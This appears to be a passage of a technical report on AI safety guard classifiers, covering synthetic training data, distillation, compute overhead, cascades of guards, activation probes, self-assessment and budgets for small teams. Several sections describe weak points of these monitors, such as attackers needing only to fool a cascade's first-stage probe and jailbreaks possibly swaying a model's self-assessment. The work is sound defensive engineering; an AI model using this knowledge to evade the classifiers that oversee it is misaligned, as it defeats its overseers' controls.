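In a pipeline like Anthropic's, the label is correct only if the generator wrote what it was told to write. A larger model probably follows instructions more reliably, but the benefit depends on which errors it avoids. Based on the earlier experiment with randomly flipped labels, cutting random errors from 10% to 2% would add only about 0.65 F1 points. Consistent errors do more damage, and a larger generator could still make them if it misreads a vague rule the same way every time.

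Lee and colleagues avoided relying on the generator for labels. They used distillation, in which a small model, the student, learns to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Their teacher was Llama Guard 3, and they minimised this loss:

L = (1 − λ) · KL(p_teacher ‖ p_guard) + λ · BCE(y, p_guard)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the guard's probabilities are from the teacher's. BCE is the same cross-entropy used to train output guards, y is the label, and λ was 0.5. For the synthetic examples, y was also the teacher's verdict, so both terms trained the guard to copy the teacher, including its mistakes. The method worked best when the team rounded the teacher's probabilities to yes or no.

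Even so, the finished guard had a higher average AUPRC than its teacher, 0.836 compared with 0.772, and cost about a quarter as much to run. The whole lead comes from ToxicChat, where the guard scored 0.755 and the teacher 0.482. The guard was slightly behind on OpenAI's moderation data and HarmBench, so the higher average doesn't mean that distillation generally produces students better than their teachers. A version trained without synthetic prompts already scored 0.684 on ToxicChat, which means most of the lead there came from the existing dataset.

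Developers can also test possible teachers before choosing one. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) picked its teacher, the model that labelled its training data, by comparing several guards on a benchmark. The benchmark's labels did not come from the teacher, so the student's score on it measures accuracy rather than agreement with the teacher.

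### Small guards built with very large models

HaloGuard's smaller version has 0.8 billion weights, but its training data depends on some of the largest models available. About 63% of the training records are in languages other than English. A Qwen model with 397 billion weights, about 500 times the size of the guard, translated prompts into Chinese, Japanese, Korean and eight Indic languages. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b translated into Arabic, Persian and Urdu, and xAI's Grok 4.20 into 25 languages, including Hebrew and various European and Southeast Asian languages. Qwen Max, another large Qwen model, translated into seven African languages.

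The developers chose several models because each did better with some scripts than with others. With rare languages, weaker models sometimes repeated the same words instead of translating. This affected over 27% of one provider's Yoruba output, and the developers added a filter to remove such text. A generator therefore needs a minimum level of ability, and that level is higher for Yoruba than for English.

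HaloGuard's results don't show that the translators had to be this large, because its developers didn't train a guard on translations from smaller models of the same families. Even with large translators, the guard had high false-positive rates in Hindi and Thai.

### Are stronger models better teachers?

Studies of chatbots have found that a stronger model's answers don't always make better training data. In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had 20 models answer the same 100,000 prompts and trained five small models on the answers. For almost all the small models, answers from Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights were better training data than answers from the version with 27 billion. Answers from Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights were also better than those from the version with 405 billion. But the largest Qwen2.5, with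 72 billion, was one of the two best sources overall, so the study doesn't show that smaller generators are better.

Xu and colleagues explain the pattern by the compatibility between teacher and student. A small model may learn little from text very unlike its own. They measure compatibility by how well the student predicts the teacher's answers before training. Answer length also affected the results, because the automatic graders preferred longer answers. GPT-4 was the worst teacher in one comparison, which they attribute to its shorter answers.

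The compatibility problem is probably smaller for guards. In these chatbot studies, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers, while a guard only has to judge the texts its generator writes.

*MedPsy* (2026) suggests that how much the choice of teacher matters depends on the type of task. It trained three versions of a medical model with 4 billion weights on the same 170,000 prompts, changing only the teacher that wrote the answers. On closed-ended medical tests, their averages differed by at most 0.41 points. On HealthBench, which grades open-ended answers, they differed by 11 points. A guard's verdict is more like a closed-ended answer, although the comparison is loose because the teacher here wrote answers, not prompts.

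*Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) also got its best results from a weaker model. It compared four models that wrote image descriptions and questions for training an image-reading model to resist harmful requests. GPT-4o mini produced more effective data than GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro, whose image descriptions were noisier. The comparison used only 60 images for each of the four models, so the result may depend on details of that pipeline.

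### An experiment that would answer the question

A direct test would cross several generator sizes with several guard sizes and keep everything else the same. The generators should come from one family. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) chose Gemma 3 for a similar purpose because it comes in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion weights. A guard experiment could use the four largest:

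1. Fine-tune all four generators on the same small set of harmful examples, so that differences in willingness don't look like effects of size. Record how often each one still refuses.
2. Give them the same constitution and instructions, and pass their output through the same filter. Keep the same number of accepted examples in every category.
3. Train guards of two sizes on each set, starting from pretrained checkpoints, and repeat each run three times.
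4. Test the guards on real harmless prompts and on attacks written by people, with labels that come from none of the generators. Compare recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

This makes 24 training runs. HaloGuard's training took 8 hours for the smaller guard and 31 for the larger on two H100 chips. If the runs here took as long, they would use 936 chip-hours and cost about $2,800 at $3 per chip-hour. Generating the examples could take more computing than training the guards. In *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025), one round of generation took about 48 hours and one round of guard training about 10.

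The test set would have to be large. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 100,000 harmless prompts produce about 100 false flags, which is roughly the minimum for setting a threshold reliably. With 5,000 attacks, a recall of 50% would have a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

A simple model of the results would be

R = a + b · log G + c · log S + d · log G · log S

where R is the guard's recall, and G and S are the sizes of the generator and the guard, each divided by the smallest size tested. The value of b shows how much a larger generator helps the smallest guard. If d is positive, larger guards gain more from larger generators, so a developer who pays for a large guard should also pay for a large generator. The researchers should also compare neighbouring sizes directly, because the benefit might level off as it did in pretraining.

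The results would be more useful with an added comparison that gives each generator the same computing budget instead of the same number of examples. A model with 1 billion weights can write very roughly 27 times as much text as one with 27 billion on the same budget, and the extra examples might make up for their lower quality.

The other is to help the smallest generator with one task at a time. If it catches up once the largest model labels its examples, its main weakness was labelling. If it catches up once it has reference texts, it mainly lacked knowledge. The researchers should run these comparisons separately for common harms, advanced chemistry and less common languages, because the best generator may differ among them.

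## How much computing does a guard add, and how has that been cut?

Training data only has to be generated once, but a guard has to run on every exchange. For a company with millions of users, the cost of that computing can determine whether it uses a guard at all. Anthropic's 2025 guards added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the main model, while the system it described a year later adds roughly 1%. Most of the saving came from running a full guard on only a small share of exchanges and screening the rest with numbers the main model had already calculated.

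### Where the 23.7% comes from

Sharma and colleagues took 1,000 real exchanges and applied the prices that Anthropic charged developers per token. The main model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* lists prices of $0.80 and $4 for the model behind the guards. For an exchange of average length, the costs work out as follows:

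| Part of the system | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost of 1,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 19,323 | 607 | $67.08 |
| Input guard | 19,323 | 1 | $15.46 |
| Output guard | 607 | 0 | $0.49 |

The guards add $15.95 to a base cost of $67.08, or 23.8%, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. Haiku cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens until a price cut in December 2024 (Willison, 2024, *Claude 3.5 Haiku price drops by 20%*). At the old prices, the guards would have added about 30%.

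The input guard accounts for 97% of the guards' cost because prompts are much longer than responses. The overhead depends on what people use the chatbot for. If a user asks a 100-token question and gets a 600-token answer, the same guards add only 6% to the chatbot's cost, since most of the money is spent on generating the answer. The overhead approaches 27% when a user pastes in a very long document and asks for a one-line summary, because the guard's price per input token is 27% of the chatbot's.

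Sharma and colleagues may have underestimated the computing an output guard adds, because they assumed that it reads each finished response once. In use, it checks the response as the main model writes it. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two guards with one exchange guard, the computing used for guarding rose by 50%. They attribute the increase to using a Haiku-sized model on responses, where the older design had used a smaller one. But responses made up only 3% of the tokens in the 2025 sample, so using a larger model on them could hardly raise the total by half. Checking a response in many small batches probably takes more computing than reading it once at the end.

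### Cascades

A cascade avoids running its expensive classifier on every exchange. Its average cost per exchange is

C = c₁ + f · c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the first and second stages and f is the fraction of exchanges escalated.

Cunningham and colleagues used a first stage about one-third the size of the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute, C = 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43. The first stage makes up 77% of that total, which is the share they report.

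By this formula, the cascade uses 2.3 times less computing than running the second stage on everything. The reported saving over the exchange guard was larger, at 5.4 times, because the team also switched to newer models and made the software more efficient. The team says the updated second stage alone used a third of the computing of the old exchange guard.

These figures don't quite agree, since 3 × 2.3 is 6.9. If the newer models and software contributed a factor of 3, the cascade contributed only 1.8. If the cascade contributed 2.3, the newer models and software also contributed about 2.3. Either way, they saved at least as much as the cascade did.

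Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because the second stage usually lets those exchanges through, and the user sees a short delay at most. Cunningham and colleagues could therefore set the first threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of known attacks.

But an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the first stage escalates 98% of attacks and the second blocks 98% of those, the cascade blocks 96%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that this could make attacks easier, since attackers only have to get a prompt past the weaker classifier. On fixed test sets, however, they found that a cascade sometimes slightly outperformed its second stage alone. They think the two classifiers made different mistakes, so the first stage removed many harmless prompts that the second would have wrongly flagged.

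By the same formula, this cascade would use a third as much compute as running the second stage on everything, even if it escalated nothing. Reducing compute much further requires a first stage that uses almost none.

### How a probe works

Each layer of a language model, meaning each successive step of its calculation, produces a list of numbers for every token. The model uses these activations to choose the next token and then has little further use for most of them. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

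z_t = w · ψ_t + b

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The sigmoid function turns z_t into a probability of harm. The value head on Anthropic's earlier output guard used the same formula, but it read the guard's own activations, so the guard had to process the whole text first. A probe reads the activations of the main model, which has to process the text anyway.

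Cunningham and colleagues give an example of a main model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe that reads all of them needs one multiplication and one addition for each, so it performs

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token.

A guard with 4 billion weights performs about 2 × 4 billion = 8 billion operations per token, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

In training, the 16-token average keeps one odd word from dominating the score. Suppose 15 tokens score −4 and one odd word scores 8. The odd word alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average score of −3.25 gives less than 4%. Much shorter or longer windows worked less well. In deployment, the probe uses an exponential moving average, which combines each new score with the previous average, so the software stores only one number between tokens.

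The researchers trained the probe with the weighted loss described earlier, which gives the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores, so a harmless opening adds little to the loss. For example, suppose a response has four smoothed scores of −4 followed by two of 3. The table compares the average loss with equal weights and with the softmax weights at τ = 1.

| Label of the whole response | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
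|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.70 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

With softmax weights, the low scores on the opening count for almost nothing if the response is harmful, and the penalty for the two false alarms is about three times as large if it is harmless.

Weighting tokens by the probe's confidence in either direction, which Cunningham and colleagues considered, would have brought the problem back, because the probe should be confident that a harmless opening is harmless. In their tests, smoothing and the weighted loss each reduced successful attacks, and using both worked best.

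They then compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two separate guards, using about 7,000 exchanges from human red teaming. With all three set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, the probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than the smaller guard and almost as well as the one built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. The team capped the exchanges at 20,000 tokens, which is close to the average input in the 2025 sample, so the test provides little evidence about very long conversations.

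Probes are known to work less well on long conversations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and those trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. If a probe averages over a whole prompt, a few dangerous lines in a long document barely change its score. Other probes, which weight some tokens more heavily, flagged too many long harmless prompts.

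Training on long prompts would have taken over ten times as much computing, so the team changed the probe's design instead. One version uses the highest score anywhere in the prompt, and another uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. The best probes performed about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model, with less than a ten-thousandth of the computing. Google now uses such probes on Gemini.

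### Why a probe and a guard do better together

Cunningham and colleagues got their best results by averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku guard. This pair let through far fewer attacks than either did alone, and fewer than the two separate guards combined. The probe's ranking of the attacks by score differed more from the Haiku guard's than the other guard's did, so the probe was more likely to catch attacks the Haiku guard missed.

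The best weighting for each pair of probe and guard was chosen on the same attacks used for testing, which may exaggerate the benefit. However, a plain average of the two did almost as well.

In Anthropic's final system, a probe checks every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a guard built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_guard

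Suppose an attacker disguises a request well enough that the guard scores it −1, while the probe scores it 4. The combined score is 1.75, so a system with a threshold of 0 would block the request, although the guard alone would not. In a month of real traffic, the system refused about one in 110 of the queries it escalated.

The cascade formula predicts the saving well. If the probe costs nothing and the system escalates 5.5% of exchanges, C is 0.055, about eight times less than the first cascade's 0.43. Cunningham and colleagues report the same factor. Their comparison of the four systems sets the cost of the older design at 100:

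| System | Relative compute | Rough overhead on the main model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 100 | 24% |
| Exchange guard | 150 | 36% |
| Cascade of two exchange guards | 27.8 | 7% |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.8% |

The last column is approximate because it assumes that the older design still added 23.7% when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it with different models. The final figure does agree with Anthropic's own estimate of roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic. The same guard would add a larger percentage to a main model that takes less compute to run.

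The researchers' headline claim of a 40-fold reduction in computing compares the final system with the exchange guard, which uses the most computing of the four. Compared with the older design, the reduction is about 29-fold.

Kramár and colleagues' cascade allows prompts with very low probe scores, blocks those with very high scores, and sends only those in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When it sent 8% of prompts to Flash, it made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. A version that used about a fiftieth of the computing needed to run Flash on every prompt still did better than Flash. But the probe can block a user without Flash checking the prompt, so its false positives matter more than in Anthropic's system.

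### Retraining the last layer

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested a method that falls between a probe and a separate guard. They copied the main model's last layer and trained the copy to classify prompts, leaving the original layer unchanged. Because the classifier shares all the earlier layers with the main model, it adds only one layer's worth of computation, plus a short question at the end of the prompt. The copy answers by predicting the next word, as Anthropic's input guards do.

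Training the main model to flag harmful prompts would also remove the need for a separate guard, but it could affect the model's other abilities and would make the classifier harder to update.

The table compares the methods. The amounts of computing given for the probes and the retrained layer are illustrative because the real amounts depend on confidential details of the model.

| Method | Cost, as a share of the main model's | Performance |
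|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% | Below a guard costing 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between guards costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe on an added question | 3% | Between guards costing 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About the same as a guard costing 25% |

Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining one. The single layer probably did so well because it works with the activations of a very large model, which already contain most of the information it needs.

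The researchers also tried each method as the first stage of a cascade, with a full-sized classifier as the second. Both the moving-average probe and the retrained layer cut the computing required by more than a factor of ten without much loss of performance. The probe was the better choice when the whole cascade had to use less than 5% of the main model's computing. The retrained layer alone uses 4.25%, so a developer with a 5% budget could escalate only 0.75% of prompts to a second stage that uses as much computing as the main model, compared with 4.9% with the probe.

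A newer method uses the whole main model as the classifier. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. The servers still hold the model's calculations for the conversation, so the only extra computing is for the instruction and a few words of output. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

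The assessment comes after the response, so it is more useful for finding misuse than for stopping an answer partway through. A 1% false-positive rate would also be high for automatic blocking, though it may be acceptable for choosing conversations to review. The conversation the model assesses still contains the jailbreak, so an attacker might be able to influence the verdict too.

### What operation counts leave out

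A probe adds almost no arithmetic, but the servers still have to move the activations to it and wait for its score. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured this overhead at the company Reflection AI. Their probe has about 350,000 weights and monitors a main model that uses about 23 billion weights for each token, so it should increase the number of operations by less than 0.002%.

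The main model ran on four graphics chips, with 64 users at once, and each token was released only after the probe had scored it. When the probe shared one of the chips, the system produced 4.8% fewer tokens per second, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. With a fifth chip just for the probe, the system lost only 0.6% of its speed. But for a single group of four chips, a fifth is 25% more hardware, so output per chip fell by about 20%, compared with 4.8% when the probe shared a chip.

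This probe is more complicated than Anthropic's because it is recurrent, meaning it keeps a running summary of the conversation and updates it with each token. It was also still improving at around a million labelled passages, whereas Cunningham and colleagues found that their linear probe stopped improving after about a quarter of their training set.

The team set the probe to flag at most 5% of difficult harmless sessions in a validation set. On new sessions, it caught 93.1% of the harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general model prompted to do the same job. On standalone requests, though, the general models did better than the probe at low false-positive rates. The probe's advantage may therefore depend on having a long session, or on how closely the requests resemble its training data.

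### What a probe depends on

A developer can put a separate guard in front of any main model, including one that another company runs. A probe, however, needs the main model's activations, which companies that sell access to a model don't normally provide. Developers who run their own model still need suitable software. Khatri (2026) points out in *Undercurrent* that most tools for reading activations are for offline research and don't work inside the programs that serve live traffic. His open-source library works inside these programs and lets developers choose whether to allow or block a request when a probe doesn't return a result in time.

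A new main model also needs a new probe, because it may represent the same idea with different activations. The developer can reuse the training examples but has to run them all through the new model. For Alfano and colleagues' probe, that would mean processing 2.1 billion tokens. A company that updates its main model every few months has to repeat this work, and the testing, for each release.

Researchers also disagree about whether probes are easier or harder to attack than separate guards. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues worried in 2025 that a probe might be weaker under direct attack, partly because it is built into the model the attacker is trying to manipulate. Anthropic argued a year later that attackers can trick a model's final output more easily than control its internal activations.

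Most of the evidence, including Cunningham, Peng and colleagues' own, can't settle this because it comes from attacks aimed at other systems. Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks on their main model, and the share that still succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the attacker received no feedback from the probe, so it could not work around it. Kramár and colleagues did test attacks that adapted to their classifiers, and report that their methods did not significantly reduce the success rate.

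The strongest evidence for probes is Anthropic's bounty on its final system, which found only one high-risk vulnerability. Any exchange the probe didn't escalate skipped the guard, so attackers could have succeeded by fooling the probe alone. But the probe's threshold was low enough that it escalated 5.5% of ordinary traffic. A probe working without a guard would need a much higher threshold to avoid refusing that many exchanges, and the bounty didn't test how many attacks would then get through.

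## What can a developer with little computing power afford?

A small team can usually afford the computing for a guard, because training one can cost less than $50 and running one takes a single modest chip, but staff time costs far more. The budget here is for a team of a few people who serve an open-weight model with 70 billion weights and handle 50,000 exchanges a day, averaging 1,000 tokens in the prompt and 500 in the response.

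If the team compresses the main model to one byte per weight, the model takes up 70 GB and fits on two 80 GB H100 chips. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put H100 rent at $2.95 an hour in late November, so two chips cost about $4,300 a month. Quoted prices vary. For mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave $2.74 for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. Rents may also fall. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply.

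A guard can run on a cheaper chip. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists the L40S, with 48 GB of memory, at $0.97 an hour, or about $710 a month.

The table compares four options. It prices skilled staff time at $100 an hour, and the hours are rough guesses.

| Option | Training | Generating data | Staff time to set up | Hosting per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open guards as released | $0 | $0 | 40 hours, $4,000 | $710 |
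| Policy-reading guard | $0 | $0 | 80 hours, $8,000 | $710 |
| Guard fine-tuned on synthetic data | $47 | $880 | 240 hours, $24,000 | $710 |
| Probe | $19 | $125 | 160 hours, $16,000 | about $215 in lost capacity |

### Using a guard that someone else has trained

The cheapest option is to download HaloGuard 1.0 for prompts and HaloGuard 2.0 for responses. The smaller version of each has 0.8 billion weights, so at two bytes per weight the two need 3.2 GB of memory in total. They could share the main model's chips, which would save the $710 but slow the main model. The team would mostly label examples from its own traffic and choose thresholds.

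*HaloGuard 1.0* trained its input guard on prompts of up to 1,200 tokens. If the guard simply cut off longer prompts, an attacker could put a harmless document first and the harmful request after the cut. *HaloGuard 1.0* recommends checking a long prompt in overlapping windows and flagging it if any window looks harmful. In its example, a 10,000-token prompt takes about four passes, and the guard reads most of the text twice. Each extra window also adds a chance of a false alarm. If each window had an independent 1% chance of one, four windows would flag a harmless document 3.9% of the time.

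If the team's rules differ from HaloGuard's, it can write them out for a guard that takes the policy as input each time it runs, such as CoPE. CoPE has 9 billion weights, needs about 18 GB of memory and fits on one L40S. Chakrabarti and colleagues report that it classifies a text in under 200 milliseconds on an A100, an older data-centre chip. At that speed, checking 50,000 prompts and 50,000 responses one at a time would take under six hours a day, so one chip is enough even if traffic is uneven.

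CoPE classifies only finished text, so if the main model writes 30 tokens a second, the team has to hold back a 500-token response for about 17 seconds or show it unchecked. Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE only in English, so a team with users in other languages would have to test it in those languages first.

### Training a small guard

A standard estimate of the computing needed for training is

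C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens the model trains on, and C is the number of arithmetic operations. Each token takes about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four more to work out how to change the weights.

The smaller HaloGuard 1.0 has 0.8 billion weights, and its developers trained it in three passes over 1,227,290 records. If a record averages 200 tokens, the training covers 736 million tokens (D) and takes 3.5 × 10^18 operations (C). An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second at the usual precision. At 30% of that speed, the training would take 3.3 chip-hours and cost about $10.

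The actual run took eight hours on two H100s, which is 16 chip-hours, or $47. This is more than the formula's estimate, possibly because small models often use less than 30% of a large chip's capacity and the records may have been longer than 200 tokens. The 4-billion-weight version took 62 chip-hours, or $183. A developer can therefore expect to pay several times the formula's estimate, but the total is still small.

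Writing the training data costs more than training the guard on it. Suppose the language models read 1,000 tokens of instructions and examples and write 100 tokens per record, including translation and checks. At an assumed $0.50 per million tokens read and $2 per million written, HaloGuard's 1,259,451 records would cost about $880, nearly 19 times the cost of training. Making fewer records wouldn't change the ratio much, because both costs grow with the number of records.

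Counting operations leads to the same conclusion. Generating or reading a token takes about two operations per weight, so a generator with G weights in use needs 2 × G × 1,100 operations per record. Training the guard on that record needs 6 × 0.8 billion × 200 × 3. The two are equal when G is about 1.3 billion. Most useful generators are larger than that, so they use more operations to produce a record than the guard uses to train on it. For a guard with 4 billion weights, the two are equal when G is about 6.5 billion.

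Cheaper models would reduce the gap between data and training costs but probably not close it. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price paid per token fell by 39% in a month, though some of that fall may come from customers switching to cheaper models. Even if the cost of generating HaloGuard's data fell by the full 39%, the data would still cost about 11 times as much as the training. The team could also generate data with its own main model during quiet hours, if that model will produce harmful examples.

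Existing data can remove most of this cost. For a multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0, Lenin and colleagues started with 1,055,192 labelled conversations in 17 languages from the public dataset PolyGuardMix. The main training run took 6.9 hours on two H100s, which would cost about $41. They then corrected the guard with newly generated examples based on its mistakes. The corrected guard reached an F1 of 83.1 on harmful responses in those languages, against 78.1 for the best Qwen3Guard model. It still missed 22% of the harmful responses in Hindi, compared with 5% in English.

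A narrow policy needs much less data. For their guards at JPMorgan, Lakara and colleagues used only 500 to 1,000 examples and a single T4, a small chip released in 2018. They used low-rank updates, which leave the original weights unchanged and train a small addition to them. If W is a table of weights with d rows and k columns, the updated table is

W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. For a table of 8,192 by 8,192 and r = 8, the team trains 131,072 numbers instead of 67 million, or 0.2%. By the six-operations rule, three passes over 1,000 examples of 200 tokens would take a T4 only a few minutes.

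### Fitting a probe

A probe reads the main model's activations, which the team can access because it runs the model itself. A typical model of this size has 80 layers with 8,192 activations each, so a linear probe that covers every layer has about 655,000 weights. The probe needs roughly 1.3 million operations per token, while the main model needs 140 billion.

The larger cost is running the training examples through the main model once. For 50,000 exchanges of 1,000 tokens, this takes 2 × 70 billion × 50 million = 7 × 10^18 operations. At 30% of an H100's top speed, that takes 6.5 chip-hours and costs $19. Generating the exchanges would cost about $125 at the prices assumed above.

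Storage could be a bigger problem. Saving every layer's activations for every token would take about 65 terabytes. Saving one average per exchange instead would take only 65 gigabytes, but the probe then can't learn where in the response the harm begins. It would be better to train the probe while the main model processes the examples, and discard the activations afterwards.

In the earlier test at Reflection AI, a probe sharing the main model's chips reduced output by about 5%. A similar loss here would cost about $215 a month, less than a third of the rent for a separate chip. But the team has to modify its serving software and fit a new probe whenever it changes the main model, and that staff time could easily cost as much as the team saves.

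### Tuning the main model instead

The team could also spend its money on alignment training. A relatively cheap method is direct preference optimisation, which trains the main model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. For a prompt x with a better response y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, the loss is

L = −ln σ( β · [ ln(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − ln(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives a response, and π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the original gives it. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the better response more than the original did. The constant β controls how far the model moves from the original.

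Suppose the team has 50,000 pairs of responses, since learning from human feedback typically uses tens of thousands of labels, and each response with its prompt has 1,000 tokens. That makes 100 million tokens. With full updates, training takes six operations per weight per token and the frozen copy adds two, so the total is 8 × 70 billion × 100 million, or 5.6 × 10^19 operations. Low-rank updates skip most of the work of calculating changes to the original weights, so they take about six operations per weight per token in total instead of eight.

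| | Full updates | Low-rank updates |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 5.6 × 10^19 | 4.2 × 10^19 |
| H100 hours, at 30% of top speed | 52 | 39 |
| Cost of one run | $155 | $116 |
| Memory, before working space | about 1,260 GB | about 140 GB |
| H100s needed in practice | about 24 | about 4 |

These figures are estimates based on current rental prices, and a real run could cost several times more, as HaloGuard's did. Full updates need far more memory because the software stores about 16 bytes for each weight it changes, plus a frozen copy of the original model. A small team may find it hard to rent and coordinate 24 chips, even for a few hours. With low-rank updates, the team doesn't need a second copy because it can recover the original model by turning off the small addition.

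Training a guard isn't always much cheaper than tuning the main model. Full preference tuning takes about 16 times as many operations as the formula gives for HaloGuard, but one run may cost only about three times as much as training HaloGuard did. Ten trial runs with full updates would cost $1,550. Hosting a guard on its own L40S costs $8,500 a year, while tuning the main model doesn't make it more expensive to run.

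Preference data can also be cheap if language models label it. Writing two responses to each prompt and having a model compare them would cost about $160 at the assumed token prices. Human comparisons at $1 each would cost $50,000.

However, these sums don't buy the same protection. When Anthropic replayed prompts from its first bounty, guards stopped far more attacks than alignment training did. A developer who tunes the main model would also have to retest its other abilities after each run, which isn't necessary with a new guard.

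Alignment compares more favourably with guards when the main model is small. For a model with 8 billion weights, the same preference tuning would take about six chip-hours and cost $18. The two HaloGuards together have 20% as many weights as this model, compared with 2.3% for a 70-billion-weight model. If the small model runs on a single L40S, running the guards on a separate chip doubles the hosting bill.

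A developer can avoid the computation that alignment takes by using a model its maker has already aligned. Many open-weight models come in a version that follows instructions and refuses common harmful requests. If the developer's tests show that these refusals cover the likely harms, it may need a guard only for rules specific to its product. Further alignment training would make sense if the model often refused harmless requests, since a guard can block a response but can't make the main model give a better one.

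### Delay and licences

Lenin and colleagues report that HaloGuard 2.0 takes 0.37 milliseconds per token when it checks 64 responses at once on an H100. That figure is the 23.7 milliseconds the guard takes to score one new token in each of the 64 responses, divided by 64. The guard can therefore keep up if each response is written at up to about 42 tokens a second. If the main model writes faster than that, users will notice the guard slowing it down.

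On an H100, the guard takes 22.2 milliseconds per token to check one response, and only slightly longer to check 64 at once, because most of the time is spent starting each operation. A cheaper chip might therefore be almost as fast, but the published measurements cover only the H100. With 64 responses at once, the guard can check 2,705 tokens a second. The team's traffic averages 289 tokens a second, so one H100 would have plenty of room for busy periods.

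Free weights can come with conditions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard have Apache 2.0 licences, which allow commercial use and modification. CoPE has an OpenRAIL licence, a type that permits broad use but forbids certain harmful uses. It is built on Google's Gemma 2, so the team should check Google's terms as well. Training data can also carry restrictions. ToxicChat's licence doesn't allow commercial use, and some companies restrict what customers may train on their models' output.

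The team can also share some of the work. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit organisation, develops free safety software and runs a community where developers exchange experience with open safety models. It also worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard. Its review tool, Coop, could spare a small team from building its own system for checking flagged content, but the team still has to decide what its policy should forbid, and someone has to review the content.

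### Costs that don't shrink with the model

A policy is as hard to write for a small guard as for a large one. Chakrabarti and colleagues describe the process as quite time-consuming, even when language models help find unclear wording. A policy on drug sales needs someone who knows the drugs and the slang, and a policy on medical advice probably needs a clinician. Two weeks of either expert's time would cost more than the computing for all the training runs in this budget.

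Training a guard takes technical skill, even when the run costs little. When Lenin and colleagues started HaloGuard 2.0's classification layer with the usual small random numbers, training collapsed and the guard gave every text the same score. Starting the layer at zero solved the problem. They also found that packing several examples into one sequence, a common way to save time, let information leak from one example into the next, because most layers in their model carry a running summary forward. An inexperienced team might spend weeks looking for the cause of such a fault.

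Red teaming costs depend on how many hours skilled people spend attacking the system. Anthropic's first bounty, whose results appeared in 2025, paid about $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of work. That works out to about $20 an hour, because most participants received nothing. A small team can't count on attracting so many volunteers. Hiring professionals for 74 hours, about as long as Trajectory Labs spent on Fable 5.1, would cost $11,100 at an assumed $150 an hour.

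HaloGuard's developers run a weekly cycle that a smaller team could scale down. Outsiders attack a chatbot with both guards active for four days, and the developers spend the next three retraining the guards. They trace each successful attack to the guard that should have stopped it. For attacks on AI agents, they hide secrets in the test system and count an attack as successful only if the agent reveals one. Checking for an exact string takes almost no computing power, and persuasive text can't fool the check, as it might fool a language model acting as judge.

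The team also has to pay people to review appeals. Nearly all of its 50,000 daily exchanges are harmless, so even a low false-positive rate produces complaints. The table uses three assumptions: a tenth of wrongly blocked users appeal, each appeal takes five minutes to review, and reviewers cost $40 an hour.

| False-positive rate | Harmless exchanges blocked per day | Appeals per day | Review time per day | Cost per year |
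|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 5 | 25 minutes | $6,100 |
| 1% | 500 | 50 | 4.2 hours | $61,000 |
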